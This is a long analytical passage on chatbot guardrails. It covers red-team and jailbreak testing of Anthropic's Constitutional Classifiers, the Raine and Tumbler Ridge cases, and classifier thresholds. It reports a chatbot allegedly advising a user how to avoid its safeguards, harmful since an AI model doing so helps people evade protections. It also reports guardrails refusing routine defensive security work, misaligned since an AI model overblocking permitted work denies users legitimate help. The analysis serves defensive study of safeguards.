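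The meaning of a published rate also depends on what it counts. In an earlier browser test, Anthropic gave an adaptive attacker 100 attempts per environment and reported a 1.4% success rate for Opus 4.5 with improved safeguards. That is the share of all attacks that worked, so the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts could be far higher.

### Vassilev's argument that every guardrail can fail

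Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), goes further in the *IEEE Security & Privacy* article *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (2026), arguing that for every finite set of guardrails there is some prompt that defeats it. Vassilev adapts the argument from Kurt Gödel's 1931 incompleteness theorem, under which no finite set of mathematical rules can prove every true mathematical statement.

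The proof, given in full in a preprint from December 2025, uses a version of Gödel's theorem that Gregory Chaitin published in 1974. It goes as follows:

1. Take the set of prompts that a policy forbids. It is infinite, because adding words to a forbidden prompt can make a longer forbidden prompt.
2. Pick a number n and consider the statement "every program that outputs the prompt x is longer than n bits". There are only finitely many programs of n bits or fewer, and each outputs at most one prompt. The statement is therefore true of infinitely many forbidden prompts.
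3. Write a program that goes through all forbidden prompts and all possible proofs until it finds a proof of this statement for some x, and then outputs x.
4. This search program is short, because n is the only part that grows. Writing n = 1,000,000 takes 20 bits. If the rest of the program takes 10,000 bits, the total is 10,020.
5. If the search ever succeeded, a program of 10,020 bits would output a prompt that, according to the proof, no program of a million bits or fewer can output. That is a contradiction, so the search never succeeds. The statement is true of infinitely many prompts, but nobody can prove it for any of them.

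The proof doesn't support Vassilev's conclusion that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy. The unprovable statement is about how long a program has to be to write out a prompt, and a guardrail can block the prompt without that information. The proof even takes this prompt from the set that the policy "deems unacceptable and blocks".

A simple counterexample leads to the same conclusion. A guardrail that blocks every message has one rule, and no prompt defeats it. This guardrail is useless, but the proof would still have to apply to it, because the proof doesn't require a guardrail to let harmless messages through.

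A sounder argument could start from Rice's theorem, which implies that no algorithm can correctly judge, for every possible program, whether running it would cause a given kind of harm. A guardrail that has to assess arbitrary code will therefore make mistakes. But they could all be false alarms, so even this argument shows only that a guardrail can't have both a TPR of 100% and an FPR of zero.

Real chatbots limit the length of prompts, so the number of possible prompts is finite. Vassilev extends the theorem to this case. In principle, though, a list of every forbidden prompt would then be a perfect guardrail, but Vassilev points out that there aren't enough resources on Earth to test every prompt within the limit.

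The conclusion may well be true even though the proof falls short. Anthropic acknowledges that no AI system on the market has perfectly robust defences, and the tests above support this. But even if a working prompt exists, attackers may not be able to find it in a reasonable time, and Vassilev notes that the proof doesn't show them how. The theorem is also meant to cover any check that runs on a computer, so it would apply equally to a guardrail with one score or fourteen.

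### Raising the attacker's cost

Even if a working attack exists, the operator can make it too expensive to find. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, an attacker needs 1/p attempts on average. If an attempt costs $1 and a success is worth $5,000, the attacker can expect a profit at p = 0.1%, where the expected cost is $1,000, but not at p = 0.01%, where it is $10,000.

NIST describes this as the aim of Vassilev's practical advice, which is to have testers look for new attacks before real attackers do, update the guardrail continually, and prepare to limit the damage and recover when an attack succeeds. Updates help because they make some of what the attacker has learned obsolete. An operator can also reduce the number of attempts by suspending accounts that repeatedly trigger the guardrail. With p = 0.1%, limiting an attacker to ten attempts instead of 100 lowers the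 chance of success from 9.5% to 1.0%, unless the attacker can easily open new accounts.

In its post on containing Claude, Anthropic focuses mostly on limiting the damage an attack can do. It argues that protection inside the model will never be 100% effective and therefore "can't stand alone". If an AI agent has no access to passwords, for example, a successful prompt injection can't make it leak them, whatever score the guardrail gave the message.

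Some harms also require more than one success, which can help the defender. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) considers someone who needs a chatbot's help with every step of a long scientific process. If there are ten steps, each with an independent 60% chance of a detailed answer, the chance of getting all ten is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. This calculation fails if the attacker can retry each step, or if one method of attack works on every question. Sharma and colleagues call such a method a universal jailbreak, and they designed their guardrail mainly to prevent it.

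### Constitutional Classifiers

Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic start with a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. For example, it permits explaining school chemistry and forbids explaining how to purify restricted chemicals. A language model writes example questions and answers for each kind. The team then translates and rewords the examples, adds simulated attacks, and trains two guard models on the result. When a new threat appears, the team can change the constitution and generate new training data.

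One guard model scores the user's message. The other scores the chatbot's reply after every token, estimating whether the complete reply will be harmful, and the system stops the reply once any score exceeds that guard's threshold. Sharma and colleagues tried different combinations of thresholds for the two guards and kept the one that caught the most attacks within fixed limits on false alarms.

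They first tested a prototype with paid red-teamers, people who attack a system to find its weaknesses. The 183 active participants spent more than 3,000 hours trying to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and could earn up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. None of their 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions with even half the detail of an unguarded model. But the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which would make it unusable as a product.

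An improved version that covered only chemical weapons cut the success rate of a large set of automatically generated attacks from 86% to 4.4%. It raised the refusal rate on 5,000 real conversations by 0.38 percentage points, which was not statistically significant, and added 23.7% to the cost of running the chatbot. The refusal rate depends on how much the policy covers. With the prototype's broader constitution, the improved method refused about 1.74% of traffic.

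Those generated attacks didn't adapt to the classifiers. In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to attack a guarded version of Claude with eight questions about chemical weapons. According to Anthropic's post *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), 339 people spent roughly 3,700 hours on more than 300,000 chats. Nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

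The demonstration gave attackers two advantages they would not normally have. They could see from an automatic grader whether an answer contained enough harmful detail, which a real attacker could find out only by trying the instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged for the whole week, while a live service could have updated them. The result is therefore better evidence about a fixed guardrail under sustained attack than about one its operator keeps repairing.

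### The 2026 successor

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), by another Anthropic team, reports that the first design had a structural weakness because it judged messages and replies separately. A reply can look harmless without the question it answers. The new system uses an exchange classifier, which scores the reply together with the conversation that led to it.

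That classifier was expensive, so the final version uses it sparingly. A linear probe reads the chatbot's internal state during every exchange, at almost no cost. If the probe's score exceeds a threshold, which happened in about 5.5% of traffic, the exchange goes to the larger classifier. The system then combines the two logits into one:

z = 0.55 × z_probe + 0.45 × z_classifier

If the probe gives 2 and the classifier gives −1, z is 0.65, or 0.66 on the probability scale. The final decision still uses a single number, computed from both scores. On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red-teaming, the errors of the probe and the classifier overlapped less than those of two separate classifiers, and combining the probe with the classifier stopped more attacks than either did alone.

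Cunningham and colleagues compared four systems. A "high-risk vulnerability" is an attack that got answers to more than five of eight weapons questions, each with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answer.

| System | Computing cost (first design = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| First design, rebuilt | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
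| Exchange classifier alone | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Final version with probe | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The clearest gain is the reduction in computing. Anthropic reports that the final version adds about 1% computing overhead when it guards Claude Opus 4, compared with 23.7% for the original classifiers.

How much refusals fell depends on the comparison. Anthropic advertises a drop of 87%, from 0.38% to 0.05%, but this compares an increase in refusals on a sample of conversations with the share of all queries that the system flagged in a month of real traffic. The final version refuses about a third less often than the rebuilt first design, and slightly more often than either of the intermediate versions. The rate is still low. At 0.05%, the system would refuse 500 of every million queries, and some of those refusals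 would presumably be correct.

The evidence for greater robustness is weaker than it looks in the table. If the final version were as easy to break as the first design, red-teamers would have found 3.7 vulnerabilities on average in 198,000 attempts, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none. The tests also used different chatbots, and some used different questions and rewards. Red-teamers found too few vulnerabilities to distinguish the final version from the two intermediate systems.

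The time needed to find an attack also measures the effort it takes. Red-teamers took an average of 27 hours to find each of four universal jailbreaks for the first design, and 100 hours to find the only one for the exchange classifier. They took 30 hours to find the single vulnerability in the final version, and it failed on at least one of the eight questions.

A successful attack can also make the chatbot less useful. Cunningham and colleagues applied two kinds of attack to Claude Opus 4 and tested it on difficult science questions. Its accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% under one attack and to 49% under the other. Because the two results differed, they warn that attackers could probably find methods that do less damage to the answers.

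Bounty hunters may not represent the most capable attackers. They found no universal jailbreak for the system with two classifiers in sequence, but experts outside the bounty programme found one, using automated tools and substantial effort. The final version's record comes from the same kind of programme, so it is weak evidence of how well the system would resist such experts.

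## Three cases from deployed chatbots

Benchmarks and red-team tests measure whether a guardrail catches a message. In a live service, people can come to harm even after a correct flag. For a guardrail to protect someone, the guard model has to give the message a sensible score, the operator has to weigh that score together with earlier ones from the same person, the result has to reach a threshold, and the action that follows has to help. Any of these steps can fail. The first two cases below led to lawsuits, so much of the public information about them comes from the parties.

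### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI that August. The *Raine v. OpenAI Complaint* (2025) alleges that OpenAI's moderation system scored every message and uploaded image and flagged 377 messages for self-harm, including 181 that scored above 50% and 23 above 90%. The flags allegedly rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April 2025. The last photograph Adam uploaded allegedly scored 0% for self-harm. According to the complaint, OpenAI's systems never stopped any of the conversations.

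These figures are the family's allegations. The complaint presents them as OpenAI's own records, but the paragraphs that give them don't explain how the lawyers obtained them. The complaint attributes the 0% to the Moderation API, which outside developers can also run on saved messages and images. Some of the scores may therefore come from a later test with that API rather than from what OpenAI's systems recorded at the time. The *Raine v. OpenAI First Amended Complaint* repeats these figures.

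If the numbers are right, a badly placed threshold doesn't explain why the conversations continued. Of the 377 flagged messages, 196 scored 50% or less, so the system was already flagging messages below that level. A threshold of 50% would still have flagged 181 messages, and one of 90% would have flagged 23. If the scores were also well calibrated, which nobody has shown, the 181 highest-scoring messages would on average include at least

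158 × 0.5 + 23 × 0.9 ≈ 100

messages that really concerned self-harm. This holds even if the messages are closely related.

The number of messages flagged each week also rose, and an alarm on that number would have caught the rise. But such an alarm would pick out heavy users as well as people in danger. The Raines say that Adam and the chatbot eventually exchanged more than 650 messages a day. Someone who sends half of 650 messages a day sends about 2,275 a week, and a guard with a false positive rate of 1% would flag about 23 of them even if all were harmless. Counting only messages with very high scores would reduce this problem, as long as harmless messages rarely get such scores.

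The last photograph is the clearest alleged failure of the score itself, since no useful threshold can catch an image that scores 0%. The family points out that OpenAI's documentation lists up to 99.8% accuracy in detecting self-harm content, but an average over test examples is weak evidence of how one unusual image will score. The complaint quotes a reply in which the chatbot correctly describes what the photograph shows. The chatbot had months of earlier messages to help interpret it, which a classifier that examines one image at a time doesn't see.

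On the day the family sued, OpenAI published *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), which does not name Adam. OpenAI wrote that its systems had sometimes failed to block content, usually because the classifier underestimated how severe it was, and that it was tuning the thresholds. That can help if harmful content scores slightly too low, but not if it scores 0%. OpenAI also wrote that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations because parts of the model's safety training may degrade. For example, the chatbot might suggest a crisis line when someone first mentions suicide, but give an answer that breaks the rules many messages later. A better threshold on a separate guardrail would not fix this problem, because it lies in the chatbot's own training.

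Hendrix (2025), in *Breaking Down the Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide*, quotes the family's related allegation that OpenAI designed GPT-4o, the model Adam used, for long conversations but tested its safety almost entirely on isolated prompts. Such tests would miss harm that builds up over many messages.

OpenAI's post also shows how much the action depends on the type of harm. When OpenAI detected a user planning to harm others, it sent the conversation to human reviewers, who could ban the account and, if the threat was serious and imminent, refer the case to the police. For self-harm, it relied mainly on the chatbot to respond with empathy and direct the person to help, and on classifiers to block replies that broke its rules. To protect users' privacy, it did not refer self-harm cases to the police. OpenAI could not have used a merged risk score to choose between these responses.

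OpenAI denies responsibility for Adam's death. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) reports that the company argued in a November 2025 court filing that his full chat history shows ChatGPT did not cause it. OpenAI says the chatbot directed him to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times, and that he told it about suicidal thoughts that began years before he first used it. The Decoder's *OpenAI rejects ChatGPT's blame for teen's suicide* adds that OpenAI accuses him of breaking its terms of use and disguising his intentions to get around its safeguards. Edelson replied that OpenAI was blaming Adam for using ChatGPT in the way it was programmed to act, according to Carrier Management (2025).

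The two sides' main factual claims can both be true. A chatbot can direct someone to help more than 100 times and still never end a conversation, and the complaint acknowledges that ChatGPT sometimes mentioned crisis resources. The two sides disagree about whether that was enough. The hundredth suggestion to call a crisis line is much the same as the first, even though the operator's systems have far more evidence of danger by then. If the family's numbers are right, the scores rose over several months but the response changed little.

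The public record is incomplete on this point. OpenAI argues in *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) that the complaint quotes the chats selectively. It gave the court the full transcripts under seal, and said in December 2025 that the family had chosen to keep only part of them sealed. The family has meanwhile widened its claims, and its lawyers allege in *News Alert* (2025) that before Adam's death OpenAI twice removed suicide-prevention safeguards to increase engagement.

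OpenAI has since added another possible action. According to *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), it may notify parents who have linked their account to a teenager's if its systems and human reviewers detect signs of acute distress. To address the accumulation of risk, OpenAI has also given the chatbot summaries of safety-related context. In OpenAI's own tests, safe responses improved by 39% in suicide and self-harm cases and by 52% in cases of possible harm to others, with no meaningful loss of quality in everyday chats. It is not known whether either change would have made a difference in Adam's case.

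A California court coordinated twelve cases against OpenAI in February 2026, according to The National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026). In December, KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths* described families still pursuing their claims in San Francisco.

### Tumbler Ridge

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. She killed her mother and younger brother at home, then five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school, before killing herself. The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026) reports that OpenAI had closed her ChatGPT account in June 2025 after a flag for concerning behaviour but had not told the police, which OpenAI doesn't dispute.

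Soon after the shooting, OpenAI said it had considered contacting the police but decided that the activity did not indicate "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others", according to CityNews' *Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT account banned in 2025 for references to violence* (2026). The company said it tries to avoid over-enforcement because an unannounced police visit can be distressing and reporting users raises privacy concerns.

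The lawsuits allege a sharper disagreement inside OpenAI. British Columbia alleges that the reviewers who read the chats found a credible risk and recommended a referral, but that the company's leadership declined (Tom's Hardware, *British Columbia sues OpenAI and Sam Altman*). The mother of a badly wounded 12-year-old says that twelve employees wanted to contact the Canadian authorities (CityNews, *Tumbler Ridge shooting victims' families suing ChatGPT parent company in California*, 2026). No court had tested the claims when the CityNews article appeared in April 2026. Later that year, OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the lawsuits.

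The initial flag worked, regardless of who is right about the reviewers. In April 2026, OpenAI described its general procedure, in which automated systems first look for signs of violence. Trained staff then read a flagged conversation in context and can dismiss it, ban the account or pass the case on for a deeper investigation, which may lead to a police report. The shooter's account met the threshold for a ban, but OpenAI judged that it did not meet the higher threshold for a referral.

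That higher threshold combined two questions, whether the threat was credible and whether it was imminent. About eight months passed between the ban and the shooting, so OpenAI could have been right in June that no attack was imminent, even if the threat was credible. A 5% chance of an attack tomorrow and a 5% chance of the same attack within a year have the same expected harm, but only the first is imminent. Waiting in the second case can make sense, because the operator may learn more before having to act. But waiting helps only if someone is still monitoring the user, and after OpenAI banned the account, it could no longer monitor conversations there.

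OpenAI has admitted that the shooter got around the ban on her ChatGPT account with a second account. A new account has no history of flags, so the operator loses what it learned from the old one unless it connects the two. British Columbia alleges that OpenAI had the user's name and e-mail address, as well as IP addresses for both accounts. The court has to decide whether this was enough to link them in time. OpenAI now says it aims to close a banned user's other accounts and detect attempts to open new ones.

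### Changing the referral threshold

OpenAI has changed how it describes its rule for referring cases to the police, and the new wording seems to make reports more likely. In August 2025, it wrote that it "may" refer a case if reviewers found an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others. In April 2026, it wrote that it notifies the police when conversations indicate an imminent and credible risk of harm to others. It also called its criteria flexible, because a user may pose a risk without discussing the target, means and timing of an attack. OpenAI didn't present this flexibility as new, so its practice may have changed less than its wording.

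The Canadian government pressed OpenAI to strengthen its safeguards after the shooting. Kevin Leyton-Brown, a computer scientist at the University of British Columbia, warned that the new policies would lead to more wrongful flags. In CityNews' *Expert warns of incorrect flagging amid OpenAI standard review* (2026), he compares the policies to automated searches for images of child abuse, which have flagged parents who photographed their own child in the bath, and to no-fly lists, which have barred innocent people.

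The argument for a single score weighs missed attacks against needless police visits. If a missed attack is 1,000 times as bad as a needless visit, the operator should report anyone whose probability of carrying out an attack is above 1/1,001, or about 0.1%. Among people just above that threshold, the police would visit about 1,000 who would never attack anyone for each one who would. Both sides therefore have a point, because the policy could be right on average and still harm almost everyone it affects. The threshold also depends on how effective the visits are, and should be about twice as high if they prevent only half of the attacks.

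Many of these judgements would be easier to assess with OpenAI's records. British Columbia's privacy commissioner ordered the company to produce documents about its policies and dealings with the shooter, but in October 2026 OpenAI asked a court to review the order. The Canadian Press reports that the commissioner is also examining whether the chatbot's responses could have influenced the shooter's behaviour.

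### The lawsuits over Tumbler Ridge

British Columbia sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in a US federal court in San Francisco on 21 September 2026. Narcity's *B.C. sues OpenAI* reports that the province accuses them of negligence, of "aiding and abetting a mass shooting" and of selling a defective product. The province wants compensation, including the cost of a new school, and a court order meant to prevent another such attack. It claims that one phone call to the police could have prevented the shooting. That is harder to prove than the fact that no call was made, because it depends on what the police would have found in June 2025 and what they could legally have done.

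Victims and witnesses have also sued. *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (The Canadian Press, 2026) reports 30 new lawsuits in early September. David Eby, then British Columbia's premier, blamed them on OpenAI's withdrawal from mediation. Altman had apologised in April for the failure to alert the police. *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits* (Weichel, 2026) reports that the company filed dozens of motions to end the cases.

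The lawsuits also concern what the chatbot wrote. CityNews' *New report on Tumbler Ridge shooter's AI chats 'deeply disturbing'* (2026) summarises two investigations by *Mother Jones*, which reported that ChatGPT had discussed gun violence with the shooter and advised her how to avoid its safeguards. If these reports are accurate, an output guard should have stopped some of the replies, so part of the failure came before any decision about the police. Later low scores would also have been weaker evidence of safety, because the user had learned how to avoid flags.

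On 3 December 2026, a federal judge ordered the release of the chat logs with narrow redactions, which include advice on weapons. According to CityNews' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026), the judge called the chatbot's responses to someone who said she was a minor with mental health problems "a central issue" in the cases. The logs should make it easier to check what the chatbot wrote, but they are less likely to settle the dispute over the referral, which also depends on what the reviewers recommended and, if anyone overruled them, why.

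### Claude Fable 5 and defensive security work

Guardrails can also fail by blocking too much. In June 2026, security researchers complained that the cyber safeguards on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 were stopping routine defensive work. Such complaints can reveal false positives but not how common they are. They also give a one-sided view of the guardrail, because researchers notice refusals right away, but no one comes forward to credit the guardrail when it prevents an attack.

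Defensive security work is difficult for any guardrail that reads only the message. Someone who wants to fix a program and someone who wants to break into it may both ask a chatbot to find the flaw in the same piece of code. If one in 100 people who send that exact request is an attacker, the correct risk score is 0.01 for all of them. A threshold above 0.01 lets the attacker through, and a threshold of 0.01 or lower blocks the 99 defenders along with the attacker. A more accurate guard model can't separate them, because the difference is in who is asking and what they will do with the answer.

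Blocking all 100 could still be a deliberate choice. It is the less harmful option if helping one attacker is more than 99 times as bad as refusing one defender. The researchers who lose the work may well consider a refusal worse than the company does, in which case they disagree with the company about the harm of a refusal rather than about the score. In other cases, a guard model might flag a plainly defensive request because it contains words such as "exploit". That would be a failure of the score, which training on more examples of defensive work could reduce.

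A low overall refusal rate would not disprove the complaints because, as with dialects, the rate can still be high for a small group of messages. To test the complaints, an operator would have to measure the FPR on defensive security requests alone.

### How much a better score would have helped

Suppose every message in the first two cases had been scored with perfect accuracy. In Adam Raine's case, the last photograph would have raised another flag. But if the family's account is right, hundreds of earlier flags had not ended a single conversation, so one more might have changed nothing unless OpenAI had made it trigger a stronger response. At Tumbler Ridge, people at OpenAI had already considered whether to call the police. They could read the messages themselves, so better scores would have added little. They needed to forecast what the user would do over the following months, which is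 much harder than recognising violent content.

Both cases suggest that a guard model's TPR and FPR can look good while the service around it fails, because these rates don't measure what happens after a flag. Neither case is good evidence that merging several harms into one number causes deaths, since OpenAI's moderation service scores each category separately and its staff could read whole conversations.

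An operator can't use these cases to decide where to put the threshold, either. They became public because people died. Other users may have had as many self-harm flags as Adam allegedly did, or lost an account over violent content, without any later harm, and such users rarely appear in court records or the news. To estimate how much danger a flag signals, someone would have to follow up a large sample of flagged accounts, including those where nothing happened. After the shooting, OpenAI was asked to review its earlier flagged cases and make sure it had reported them properly to the police. If such a review also traced what happened to the users, it could provide some of the data needed for that estimate.

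## Guardrails that keep more than one number

A guardrail can keep more information than a single score by scoring each kind of harm separately, by applying a policy written for the service, or by measuring how unfamiliar a message is. Each method addresses a particular weakness of the single score but adds errors, delay or work for human reviewers.

### A threshold for each kind of harm

Separate scores can serve both the homework app and the coding assistant, which couldn't share a single score because they need to be stricter about different harms. The app can block any message that scores at least 0.10 for self-harm or at least 0.50 for a cyberattack, and the coding assistant can swap the two thresholds. The app then blocks message M (self-harm 0.30, cyberattack 0.02) and allows message N (self-harm 0.05, cyberattack 0.20), while the coding assistant allows M and blocks N.

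The main cost is false alarms, because a harmless message now has to pass every check. If ten checks each have an FPR of 1% and their errors are independent, the share of harmless messages that at least one of them flags is

1 − 0.99¹⁰ = 9.6%

The total false positive rate could be as low as 1% if all the checks flag the same harmless messages, or as high as 10% if no two checks flag the same one. If their errors are independent, each check needs a false positive rate of about 0.1% to keep the total near 1%, which lowers its true positive rate. The table shows how much lower, assuming the scores of harmful and harmless messages follow bell curves of equal width.

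| AUROC of the check | TPR at 1% FPR | TPR at 0.1% FPR |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 83% | 58% |
| 0.95 | 50% | 22% |
| 0.90 | 30% | 10% |

The operator doesn't have to divide the false alarms equally. With ten checks that each have an AUROC of 0.95, giving half of the 1% to the check for weapons raises its TPR from 22% to 40%. The other nine checks share the rest, and the TPR of each falls to about 18%. Whether that is a good trade depends on how much worse the operator thinks weapons are than the other categories.

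Stricter thresholds also take more data to set. With 10,000 harmless messages, only the ten highest scores determine a threshold with an FPR of 0.1%, and the actual rate could easily be between 0.05% and 0.17%. To set each threshold with the same relative precision as a single 1% threshold set on 10,000 harmless messages, the operator would need 100,000.

Separate thresholds can also miss a message that is moderately suspicious in several ways. A message that scores 0.08 for self-harm and 0.45 for a cyberattack falls below both of the homework app's thresholds. But with the app's costs, D = 0.08 × 10 + 0.45 × 1 − 0.47 × 1 = 0.78, so the app should block it. If an operator knows the costs and the category scores are well calibrated, a weighted sum of the scores works better than separate thresholds.

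### Guarantees for each category

Some operators want a guarantee for every category, because a guardrail can be reliable on average and still do badly on self-harm. *Available Guardrails* (Priye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calculates how many labelled examples this takes for gates that act only when their confidence is high enough and otherwise leave the decision to someone else.

Suppose a gate must get at least 90% of its decisions right, and the operator tests this by counting its errors on a labelled sample. The gate passes if it makes so few errors that a gate with a 10% error rate would have at most a 5% chance of doing as well. With 179 examples, that means at most 11 errors. A gate with a true error rate of 5% would make about nine errors on average and would pass 80% of the time.

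With fifty categories, each test has to be stricter, because a bad gate has fifty chances to pass by luck. Each category then needs 450 examples, or 22,500 in total. The number of categories matters less than how close the gate's true error rate is to the limit. If that rate is 9% instead of 5%, each category needs 13,407 examples.

Priye and colleagues also tried this on a simple classifier that decides which online comments to block. With one guarantee of 90% precision, it could decide 97% of comments automatically. With separate guarantees for five groups of comments, it could decide 85%. Splitting can help at first, since each group gets its own threshold. For a film recommender with a target of 80%, the share of cases it could handle rose from 65% to 79% with two groups, but fell to 47% with all eighteen groups.

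An operator who has too few examples can merge categories. But a guarantee that covers self-harm and fraud together can hold even if the gate is often wrong about self-harm. Priye and colleagues therefore advise against merging groups that a service has to keep separate, for legal reasons for example.

### Guards that read the operator's policy

A guard model that takes a written policy as input gives each operator a different score for the same message. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard works this way. The homework app's policy could block self-harm content even in doubtful cases, and the coding assistant's policy could allow questions about malware that help with defence. A policy can also contain exceptions and definitions that category weights can't express, and the operator can change it without retraining the model.

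However, a model may apply a written rule badly. On FlexBench, GPT-5 did worse than FlexGuard even when given written rules for each level of strictness, although that test favours FlexGuard. A fairer test of how well models apply written policies would use policies that rank the harms differently, as those for the homework app and the coding assistant do.

Reasoning about a policy in writing also takes time. *RealGuard* (2026) presents a guard model that reasons in its internal states instead of in words, and compares it with GuardReasoner, which writes out a rationale before its verdict. The comparison covers ordinary safety classification rather than custom policies.

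| Guard model (8 billion parameters) | Time per check | F1 on user requests | Average F1 on three tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GuardReasoner | 792 ms | 80.98 | lower than RealGuard's |
| RealGuard | 57 ms | 82.82 | 84.91 |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen | 64 ms | higher than RealGuard's | 84.50 |

GuardReasoner took about fourteen times as long as RealGuard and was less accurate. Checking a million messages one at a time would take it 220 hours instead of 16. RealGuard's lead over Qwen3Guard is small, at 0.41 points, and the Qwen3Guard figures use the looser of two ways to count its "controversial" verdict. The comparison provides no evidence that a written rationale improves accuracy on standard categories, though it might on a policy that the guard has never seen.

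A rationale can help a reviewer see which rule the guard applied, but it can be wrong, as in FlexGuard's rating of the torture example. Each edit to a policy can also change the scores, so the operator has to measure the FPR again and may need a new threshold.

### A second number for unfamiliar messages

A second score that measures unfamiliarity, like the one in Sangfor's system, helps the operator decide how much to trust a low risk score. If two messages both get a risk score of 0.02, the guardrail can pass the familiar one and abstain on the unfamiliar one by sending it to a human reviewer or a stronger model.

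Abstention is a third action, and it creates more review work as traffic grows. If the guardrail sends the most unfamiliar 1% of a million messages to reviewers, reading those 10,000 messages at 30 seconds each takes about 83 hours. The workload can rise suddenly when users or topics change, because threshold shift can affect the unfamiliarity threshold too. An unfamiliarity score can also miss a new harm in ordinary wording, as AdaptiveGuard did.

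When a guardrail uses two scores, the operator needs to set their thresholds together, as *CARE* (Bedi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) shows. The paper's system helps clinicians check medical summaries written by a language model. It highlights sentences from the patient's record that seem both important and missing from the summary. The target was to leave no more than 15% of true omissions unhighlighted, on average per document.

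Bedi and colleagues set the threshold for importance alone, then added a second condition with an uncalibrated threshold. The system missed between 18.8% and 49.8% of omissions, depending on the type of document. A second condition joined by "and" can only remove highlights, so the share of misses can only stay the same or rise. The same would happen if a guardrail that reviews messages with a suspicious score were limited, to save work, to those that are also unfamiliar. Joining the conditions with "or" can only reduce the share of misses or leave it unchanged, but it adds false alarms.

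To calibrate both thresholds, Bedi and colleagues tested 441 pairs of values in a fixed order, starting with the pair that highlights the most text. They stopped at the first pair that the data couldn't show to be within the target, then chose the passing pair that left the least text to review. Calibration requires at least 19 labelled documents because, with a true miss rate of 15%, the chance of a perfect result on 19 documents can be as high as 0.85¹⁹, or 4.6%, which is just within the 5% that the method tolerates.

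The calibrated system met its target on all five types of document, but it saved reviewers little effort on long ones. It highlighted 26% of the sentences in radiology reports and 66% of those in the records behind discharge summaries, which left reviewers with about two-thirds of the source to read.

Human review may also help less than the number of highlighted problems suggests. In a trial with three clinicians and 75 reviews, the share of omissions that either the clinician or the system pointed out rose from 50.4% to 79.0%, with no increase in time. That measure counts a highlight even if the clinician ignored it. The share that clinicians marked themselves rose only from 50.4% to 60.3%, a difference that could be due to chance. An automatic check of the edited summaries found that omissions fell by similar amounts with and without the system. An operator who adds human review to a guardrail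 should therefore measure the reviewers' final decisions as well as how many messages reach them.

### What a change in traffic does to a guarantee

A guarantee based on labelled examples holds only while new messages resemble those examples. Priye and colleagues tested this with a gate that decides whether an assistant has understood what a user wants. They raised the share of out-of-scope requests, for which the assistant has no suitable function, from 6.25% in the original pool to 30%.

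| Response to the change | Precision (target 90%) | Share of requests the gate handles |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the old thresholds | 75.3% | not reported |
| Reweight with the true new share | 93.5% | 45.5% |
| Reweight with an estimated share | 86.7% | 68.7% |

Reweighting adjusts the mix of labelled examples to match the new traffic and then sets the thresholds again. Reweighting with the true share restored the guarantee, but the gate left more than half of the requests undecided. In practice, an operator has to estimate the share. With an estimate, the gate decided more requests but missed its target. It would get roughly nine out of 100 requests wrong, compared with three when it used the true share.

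Priye and colleagues then tried a change that reweighting can't repair. They kept the requests the same but turned some of the gate's confident, correct answers into errors. Something similar could happen to a guardrail if a group of users adopted an innocent phrase as a code word for a drug. The messages would look the same, so detecting the change in meaning would require new labels. When the change affected 5% of these answers, new labels restored precision to 91.3%, but the gate handled only 51.7% of requests, and when it affected 10%, the gate handled none.

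Monitoring was too slow to help much. With correct labels for 5% of the traffic, the monitor detected a change of 2.5% within 2,000 checks only 11.3% of the time. All these figures come from routing requests, and a harm guardrail could do better or worse. But monitoring would probably be harder when harm is rare, since most of the labelled messages would be harmless.

### Conformal prediction sets

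Conformal prediction replaces the score with a set of labels that the model can't rule out. An operator who wants the true label to be in the set at least 90% of the time can build the sets as follows:

1. Take 99 labelled messages that the guard model has not trained on.
2. For each one, compute 1 − p, where p is the probability that the model gives to the correct label. A high value means that the model found the correct label surprising.
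3. Sort the 99 values and take the 90th smallest. Suppose it is 0.65.
4. For a new message, keep every label whose value of 1 − p is at most 0.65, which means every label with a probability of at least 0.35.

Three messages show what can happen.

| Harmless | Self-harm | Fraud | Resulting set | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.04 | 0.06 | harmless | allow |
| 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.08 | harmless, self-harm | review |
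| 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.33 | empty | review |

The 90% comes from counting. If the new message is of the same kind as the 99 others, its value is equally likely to fall in any position when all 100 values are sorted. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the 90 lowest, in which case the set includes the true label. This holds even if the model is inaccurate or poorly calibrated, but a bad model produces larger sets, so reviewers get more messages.

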